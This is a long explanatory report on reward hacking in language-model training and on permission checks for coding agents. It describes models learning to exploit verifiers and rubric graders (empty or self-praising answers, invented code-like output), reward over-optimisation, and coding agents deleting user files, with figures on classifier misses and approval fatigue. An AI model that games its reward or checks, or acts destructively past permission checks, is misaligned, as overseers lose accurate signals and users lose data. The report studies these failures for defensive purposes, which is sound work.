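| Checker | Mathematics, first collection | Mathematics, second collection | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
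| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and untuned model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The collapse is not visible in the first column, where the run with the fine-tuned verifier appears slightly better than the one with rules alone because its best checkpoint dates from before the damage. A developer with a trustworthy separate test can recover that checkpoint and lose only computing time. Relying on the reward would instead lead to one of the last checkpoints, which had the highest rewards and some of the worst answers. The other two columns show that the fine-tuned verifier could also do harm that choosing a checkpoint did not repair. In general science, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

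General-verifier's results suggest that fine-tuning does not always cause this failure. They also support using learned verifiers, since the gain over rules alone was largest in general science, where the rules wrongly rejected the most answers.

### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of wrong answers, built to look acceptable or to confuse them. One kind states that the answer is correct but gives no answer. The untuned model accepted 21.7% of these, and the fine-tuned version accepted 35.0%, even though it made fewer errors on ordinary answers.

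The untuned and fine-tuned models both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. xVerify, a family of small verifiers from another group, outputs only the verdict and was almost never fooled. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a misleading answer cannot influence reasoning that the verifier never writes, and because training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore surface features.

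They also trained a model with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify in the hybrid. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment through iteration 550, and the model's score on a hard mathematics contest peaked at the end. This was a single run, and it ended only about 100 iterations after the point where the other verifier had failed.

The next table compares results on the fixed tests with what happened in training. False alarms and misses are counts per 1,000 correct answers in the first collection, calculated from the published precision and recall. The fourth column covers only the learned verifier and averages over all 13 kinds of constructed answer.

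| Checker | False alarms | Misses | Constructed answers accepted | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 65 | 5 | – | stayed close to GPT-4o |
| Rules and untuned model | 32 | 14 | 12.3% | stayed close to GPT-4o |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 27 | 17 | 18.8% | diverged after 450 iterations |
| Rules and xVerify (3 billion) | 23 | 8 | 0.4% | stayed close to GPT-4o |

The second and third rows are so similar on ordinary answers that nobody could have predicted such different results from those scores alone. The constructed answers often fooled the untuned verifier too, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues think that model was too weak to discover how, so a stronger one might succeed.

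In this study, GPT-4o labelled the fixed test, supplied the labels for fine-tuning and served as the "oracle" that revealed the hacking. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted some kind of answer, the fixed test would count a verifier's identical error as correct, and the oracle would not expose a model that exploited it. The human check covered ordinary answers, not the strange ones that appear late in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of empty or generic answers on average. Benchmark accuracy also fell, so the collapse was real. But the small gap in the xVerify run shows only that xVerify agreed with GPT-4o. The rising contest score is better evidence that the run was healthy.

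### Why the error rate does not predict the outcome

If a checker's errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is the false-alarm rate, and a wrong answer earns one with probability *m*, the miss rate. The difference between the two is the strength of the training signal:

*J* = 1 − *a* − *m*

With 14% false alarms and almost no misses, *J* is 0.86, so the model should still learn in the right direction, only a little more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems, which lowers *J* to 0.2. The model still scored 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. A different model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the formula is a rough guide even for random errors.

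The errors of real checkers follow patterns, and a model can learn to produce those patterns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format, which only delayed training. When it accepted every answer that contained a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With a polite opening word, the model kept solving problems, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. With a word associated with programming, the model began to write code-like text with invented results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

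The initial miss rate did not predict which of these would happen. In one comparison, a checker that accepted answers near the correct one on either side caused only a plateau, while one that accepted them on only one side caused a collapse, even though it made strictly fewer errors at the start. How much extra reward the pattern earned and how often the model already produced it mattered more. The model did not exploit a word that earned the false reward only half the time.

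The same reasoning explains how a hybrid with so few misses on ordinary answers could fail. Suppose a model solves 10% of the hardest problems, and its verifier accepts meaningless answers to 30% of them. A meaningless answer to one of those problems then receives, on average, three times as much reward as a real attempt. The model must first produce such an answer by accident, but it has many chances during training. With 1,024 problems per iteration and eight answers to each, 450 iterations produce about 3.7 million answers, compared with 8,000 in the fixed test.

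A meaningless answer also works on many problems at once. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolated this effect with 64 problems and a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the miss rate fixed. Hacking increased as more problems shared an answer, at every learning rate at which training settled down. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so it came from what the model carried over from one problem to another.

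Natural misses do not always do much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared training with ordinary and stricter tests for computer programs. It reports that errors the ordinary tests missed inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged.

### Graded scores within fixed limits

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) give the rules a larger role. Their method, HERO, adds a reward model that gives each answer a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong verdict. They first compared several checkers on 750 answers to problems chosen because their answers are hard to check.

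| Checker | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rules | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Best rules | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| General-verifier | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 37.6% | 18.1% |

Here the learned verifier was worse than the best rules on both counts. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted far more correct answers than any rule did, but it also accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

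HERO therefore uses the reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the rules. If *s* is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each group of accepted or rejected answers, the reward is

−*α* + 2*αs* for a rejected answer, and (1 − *β*) + 2*βs* for an accepted one

With *α* and *β* at 0.05, answers the rules reject receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers they accept receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. However badly the reward model errs, no rejected answer can outrank an accepted answer to the same problem. This worst-case guarantee preserves the rules' ordering even where the rules accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

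The guarantee is weaker when the rules reject every answer to a problem. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which scales up the small differences between rewards in the range −0.05 to 0.05 to the same size as those on other problems. The reward model's scores alone then determine what the trained model learns from that problem. HERO can also help most in these cases, because the trained model would learn nothing from the rules alone.

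In the main experiment, HERO scored 62.0% on problems with easily checked answers, compared with 58.3% for rules alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. On hard-to-check problems, it scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% and 54.6%. GPT-4o graded the answers to this second set, so part of that difference could reflect its preferences. A second base model showed smaller gains. On the easily checked problems, averaging the two rewards did about as well as rules alone or slightly worse, so the fixed limits seem important.

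Tao and colleagues also trained with only the reward model, without the rules. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in about 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard benchmark first reached about 75% and then fell to almost zero. On two sets of easily checked problems, training remained stable.

### Stronger verifiers in 2026

Most of the verifiers that failed in these experiments were small, and much better ones are now available. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had people label 2,000 answers, half of them correct. With this even split, a verifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to twice its share of wrong verdicts. The sum was 66% for Math-Verify and 8% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Math-Verify's total comes mostly from multiple-choice and text answers, which it handles badly because it is a library for mathematical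 expressions.

A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five good models had split three to two. Only 291 are correct, so a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Math-Verify scored 76.0%, GPT-4o 72.6% and gpt-oss-120b 87.9%. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tended to accept wrong answers in such cases, which is more dangerous in training than rejecting correct ones.

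A second benchmark named *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors better. It contains 3,989 university-level science and mathematics problems, each with one answer, and 45% of the answers are correct. Its accuracy and recall figures imply that the verifier Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned missed about 22% of the wrong answers and rejected 14% of the correct ones. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify missed about 7% and rejected 15%. Reporting misses separately would therefore have given some warning about the fine-tuned verifier, even on ordinary answers.

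Training experiments also favour stronger verifiers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong learned verifier mattered most when the answers to the training problems were hard to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as judges of medical answers. With GPT-4o-mini, quality on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, quality was still improving at the last checkpoint.

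A large model is not necessarily a reliable verifier. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the constructed answers, but a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi cite another test, with different inputs, in which the same general model accepted 66.8% of empty or generic answers. A low miss rate on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make similar errors. In one study, nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

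The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the verifiers tested here and would probably make fewer misses. But the models in training are also more capable, and better at finding the misses that remain. As with the driving controller and its monitor, developers have to test each new verifier together with the model it will train. They can do this with little effort by regularly checking a sample of rewarded answers by independent means. If a sample of 1,000 answers from one iteration contains no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 25 of the 8,192 answers in an iteration like those above. Training could start reinforcing misses after only a few, so developers need to repeat the check throughout the run.

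## Rubrics and reward models

An answer checker compares each response with a stored answer. This does not work for requests such as health advice or a letter of complaint, which have many good responses. For these, developers can write a rubric, which lists what a good response must do and avoid, or train a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between them. In both cases, training uses the resulting score as the reward, so the score comes under the same optimisation pressure as an answer checker.

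The shift from hand-written to learned safeguards has partly reversed. By 2022 developers often trained reward models on people's preferences. Since 2025 many have gone back to written rubrics, but language models now do the grading.

### Criteria, grades and their combination

A score depends on the criteria, the grade on each criterion, and the method of combining the grades. People can specify each of these or leave it to a model.

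| Design | Criteria | Grading | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching script | written | written | written |
| Rubric with a weighted sum | written | learned | written |
| Rubric with one overall rating | written | learned | learned |
| Judge that adds its own criteria | partly learned, readable | learned | learned |
| Preference-trained reward model | learned, not readable | learned | learned |

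The prompt in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) follows the fourth design. It gives a language model some general criteria and asks for further criteria, their weights and an overall score.

Whether a developer can tell why a response got its score depends on the rubric's criteria and how they are graded. If a model grades each criterion separately, the developer can see which ones the response failed, but each grade is still a model's output.

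Whether a veto holds depends on how the grades are combined into a score. If a program sets the score to zero whenever the grader reports a breach of a hard rule, no other grade can make up for the breach. This guarantee holds in the worst case, but only for reported breaches. How reliably the grader detects breaches is a statistical question. The guarantee is weaker still when the veto exists only in a prompt. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) uses one prompt that labels each criterion "Hard Rule" or "Principle" and another that tells the judge to assess the "Gatekeeper" criterion along with the rest. Unless a program enforces such labels, the judge can give a high score to a response that breaks a hard rule.

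If a rubric's score is a written weighted sum of its item grades, a developer can double the weight of one item and recalculate every old score from the stored grades. This can reorder two responses to the same prompt only if their grades on that item differ. A preference-trained reward model has no separate weight for each item, so its developers need new preference data and another round of training to make the same change.

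### Learning a score from preferences

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores of responses *A* and *B*, then

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% probability. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the response that people chose.

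The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "forbidden". The data record which response people preferred but not why, so the model has to learn from many examples how much accuracy, tone and length each matter.

### A polished answer that breaks a hard rule

Suppose a user asks a health chatbot how to treat a headache. Under the rubric's one hard rule, a response that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label scores zero. The other items are naming a suitable medicine (weight 3), explaining when to see a doctor (weight 2) and having a clear layout (weight 1). Response *A* is warm and meets all three weighted items, but it recommends twice the maximum dose. Response *B* is plain and poorly laid out, but it recommends a safe dose.

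Under the rubric, *A* scores 0 and *B* scores 5/6, or 0.83. Suppose a reward model gives both responses 2 points for content, then gives *A* 1.5 more for style and takes off 1 for the overdose. *A* scores 2.5 and *B* scores 2, because the style bonus outweighs the overdose penalty. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose *A* 62% of the time.

If GRPO, the training method from the previous section, compares only these two responses, the rubric gives *B* an advantage of +1 and *A* an advantage of −1, while the reward model gives the opposite. The narrow margin doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

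The veto has two weaknesses. If every response to a prompt breaks the rule, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. And if the grader misses the overdose, *A* scores 1 and outscores *B*. As with answer checkers, a phrasing the grader always misses is more dangerous than occasional random misses.

### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early chatbot training system that combined a graded rubric with a reward model. The researchers wanted OpenAI's models to refuse unsafe requests briefly and politely while still answering safe ones. They divided this policy into propositions that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Written rules set out which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.

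A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

*R* = *R*(reward model) + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

where each *φ* is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal". The reward model in this sum learned only from judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights *w*, the researchers generated four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses as the rules required. This takes a few minutes on a laptop. The method needed human labels for only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

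For comparison, annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated responses to the same safety prompts, and the researchers trained another reward model on those ratings. People then judged the finished chatbots on 353 prompts. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
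| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Rule-Based Rewards achieved the best balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals, but the chatbot trained on human ratings was safer. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals might choose that chatbot. Its perfect safety score came from only 70 prompts that called for a refusal, so by the rule of three, it could still fail on up to about 4% of such requests. In a larger automated test, 1.0% of its responses contained unsafe content, compared with 6.1% for Rule-Based Rewards.

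In the first attempt to train on human ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data included a refusal that annotators had marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers had to add a bad refusal to every safe prompt and train again. The written rules penalise needless refusals directly, which avoided this problem.

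The written part is also easier to adjust. With the fitted weights, a medium-sized model produced no unsafe content in 94.5% of its responses and answered 93.7% of safe requests. With large weights set by hand, the figures were 98.6% and 87.7%. In both versions the parts are added together, so a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh a breach. HERO, the hybrid from the previous section, prevents this by confining the learned score to fixed ranges.

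The results also depend on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly on average, and the smallest judged 43.8%. Chatbots trained with better graders refused fewer safe requests.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far training can push a learned score before the responses get worse. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then selected responses with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and measured the gold score.

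The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's with *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For picking the response with the highest proxy score out of *n*, and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) and *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

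respectively, where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the second at ln *d* = *α*/*β* − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot did not over-optimise more. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Developers cannot use these results to choose a safe stopping point in advance, because finding the peak requires the gold score, which in practice means collecting fresh human judgements.

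Later work found a similar pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to decide how much to collect.

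### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with hand-written rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version trained only on tasks with checkable results. The model earned one reward for correct results, which a program checked by comparing mathematical answers with stored ones or running code against tests, and another for following the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

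R1-Zero's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The scale of training supports their caution, since R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512 responses each), and each would have been a chance to exploit a flaw in a learned reward model.

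The developers used learned rewards for general requests, where no program could check the answer. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear preference. To reduce two known biases, they randomised the order of the two responses and balanced their lengths. They trained a second model to recognise unsafe responses, using 106,000 labelled examples.

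These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The developers limited the damage by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. If the number of responses per step stayed the same, those 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, or about 4% of R1-Zero's total.

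*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports that over this stage the model's scores rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, a similar test. Its programming-contest rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the earlier decline did not recur. Because the stage combined learned and rule-based rewards, these changes can't be credited to either alone.

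The two general scores deserve some caution. Language models award them, and the preference data came from a model prompted in Arena-Hard's own format, so training may partly have taught R1 to write responses that such judges score highly. But R1 also tied for first place in January 2025 in a style-adjusted public ranking based on people's votes between anonymous responses.

### Rubrics graded by language models

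The new rubrics usually apply to a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. They labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). GPT-4o-mini then graded a 7-billion-parameter model's responses during training.

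One version graded each criterion separately and combined the grades in a hand-written weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. These weights do not give the Pitfall criterion a veto, because a response that commits the error can still outscore one that avoids it. A rubric with four Essential criteria, three Important, two Optional and one Pitfall has a total weight of 7.6. A response that commits the error but meets every other criterion scores 6.7/7.6, or 88%, while one that avoids the error but misses one Essential criterion scores 87%. A weighted sum guarantees that a response with the error scores below every response without it only if the error's weight is greater than all the other weights combined.

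The second version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating. It performed better than the explicit weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to interpret but brittle. However, changing a weight no longer had a predictable effect on the rating.

The table compares several rewards on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. In all three rubric rows, the judge gave an overall rating.

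| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over the plain rating came from showing the judge a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in these tests, so a grading error that the model learned to exploit in training could also have raised its test score. The relative improvement over the plain rating was 31% on the main medical test but at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which hardly depends on a judge.

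Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematical rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning even if the final answer is right. One such design, the Rubric Reward Model, grades the whole solution, whereas the hand-written checker checks only the final answer.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, argues that concrete criteria make scores less affected by the judge's biases. That is plausible for a fixed set of responses, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better of two answers. But a model trained on those scores can learn to exploit the biases that remain.

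### Errors in the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants biases in the reward to study how a model discovers a judge's bias. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The experiments tested four features on each of two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to get the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

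The model discovered a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good responses early in training. Ordinary training then made the feature more common before the model exploited it. A bias that resembles quality may therefore be the most urgent to fix.

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. Training with it lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the same training without it raised the score to 33.3. On HealthBench, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus but rose to 47.4 without it. The Arena-Hard score hardly changed in the run that lowered the instruction-following score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also have favored the model's new habits.

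A grader's natural errors can be just as useful to a model in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which compared GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as graders, collected 53,447 cases in which a grader credited a criterion during training that all three of a panel of stronger models rejected. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion, although the grader's instructions expressly ruled out credit for this. In another 35%, the grader credited something the response did not say, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might therefore help with either grader.

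### Errors in the rubric

Even a perfect grader would not fix a rubric that leaves something out. In the same study, the panel of three models compared responses from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when asked to apply the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when asked only which response was better.

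On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became much longer and contained more false claims. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission items they met fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an item that rewards advice to consult a doctor. A model can satisfy it by adding the same disclaimer to every response.

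This limits what we can conclude from the previous section's finding that quality on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, kept improving with the stronger grader. On HealthBench, 76% of the rubric weight also rewards responses for what they include. The improvement is good evidence that the model was not merely fooling its grader, but it cannot show that the responses were better overall. The opposing judgment also comes from language models, and the study did not have doctors settle the disagreement.

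A preference-trained reward model could in principle penalise rambling that no rubric item mentions, because people see the whole response when they choose. But developers can find the imbalance in a written rubric by reading it, and then add items. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes remedies to use during training, such as combining several reward models, or hiding a random subset of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

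### Does high agreement predict good training?

Researchers usually test a reward model or judge on pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The model or judge is scored on the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The score depends heavily on which pairs are used. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) lists GPT-4o's scores as 88% on the benchmark RewardBench and 68% on another, JudgeBench.

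Developers can compare a rubric with a reward model in the same way, by counting how often both favour the same response. For the headache rubric, suppose that 100 of 10,000 test pairs contain a polished answer that recommends an overdose and a plain, safe answer. The reward model could prefer the overdose answer in all 100, while the rubric prefers the safe one. If they agree on every other pair, their agreement rate is still 99%. If developers then train a chatbot on the reward model, it learns to write polished answers that recommend overdoses. Once half of the pairs are like these 100, agreement drops to 50%, although neither the rubric nor the reward model has changed.

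Agreement still has some predictive value. Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with equal errors on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this. The comparison of rubric graders gives a clearer result. Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader agreed with the panel's majority on individual criteria. During training, they counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected.

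| Grader and subject | Agreement before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |

Higher agreement went with less exploitation, though the table covers only two graders and one run per row. But the agreement rate poorly predicted the amount of exploitation. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria in the first test, but 39% of the new credits were wrong even at the start of training. Training favours whatever earns credit, so the grader's errors are much more common among new credits than among ordinary responses.

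Agreement on criteria also doesn't show what the rubric omits, since both sides grade against the same list. Testing for omissions requires judges, preferably human, to compare whole responses without the rubric, and those responses should come from late in training.

The study also offers a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers had the model write answers after showing it the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric, the two probabilities converge. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, they stopped converging partway through training, while the training reward rose almost to the end. In all four runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the best score from the panel. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training, but it only detects when the model has stopped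 learning the rubric, so it would not have flagged the long and less accurate medical answers.

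## Permission checks for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on a real computer. A permission check allows or blocks each action. An error in this check can let the agent delete someone's data immediately, whereas a grader's error distorts a model's training.

Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex asked the user to approve most actions that could do harm. Both companies now offer a language model that decides in the user's place, and Anthropic has made it the default. In Anthropic's tests, this check stopped far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people did. Independent tests found that it does badly when the user's request doesn't specify what the agent may act on. Neither company presents its check as a guarantee.

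### Allow rules and tired people

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default required the user to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could write allow rules, which approved matching commands in advance, and deny rules, which blocked them. The old safeguard therefore combined readable rules with a person who answered a prompt when no rule applied.

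This arrangement had a worst-case guarantee that no shell command ran unless a rule or a person had approved it. But the guarantee was only as good as the approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would accept most of them too. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval. They seem to read plans but approve commands without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue.

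Researchers outside Anthropic describe the same habit. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user's review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust.

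*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they commented less often. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over those months, so the study can't prove that the reviewers grew careless.

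Users also weakened the rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users may still have been paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Even so, the safeguard that Anthropic replaced was much weaker in practice than it was under its default settings.

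### Three tiers and two stages

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that match the allow rules still in force.
- File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them through version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

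The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like some newer content filters, it applies a written policy. The policy contains more than twenty block rules, for example against destroying data or sending it to outsiders, along with exceptions and a description of which systems count as trusted. Users can edit all three.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the same model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can lift a block but can't add one, so this is an overrule design. If the action stays blocked, the session continues, and Claude receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

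The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Explanations could lead it to approve actions it should block, and results can contain hostile text from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at recognising dangerous actions. But without the results, it lacks facts that appear only there, such as who owns a computing job the agent wants to cancel.

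A command that matches an allow rule never reaches the classifier, so auto mode suspends the broadest old rules, such as one that allows every shell command. It keeps narrow ones, such as one that lets Claude run the project's tests. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its list of rules to suspend would be incomplete. Anthropic's *Permission modes* records one later addition, a type of rule that had let some commands run without review.

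Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow allow rule can approve a command with a harmful option that the rule's author did not foresee. Users can avoid this with a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but then nearly every shell command has to wait for the classifier.

### The first error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions that it had collected or generated itself.

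| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 such actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two stages together would wrongly block fewer than one. But adding the second stage also made misses two to three times as common.

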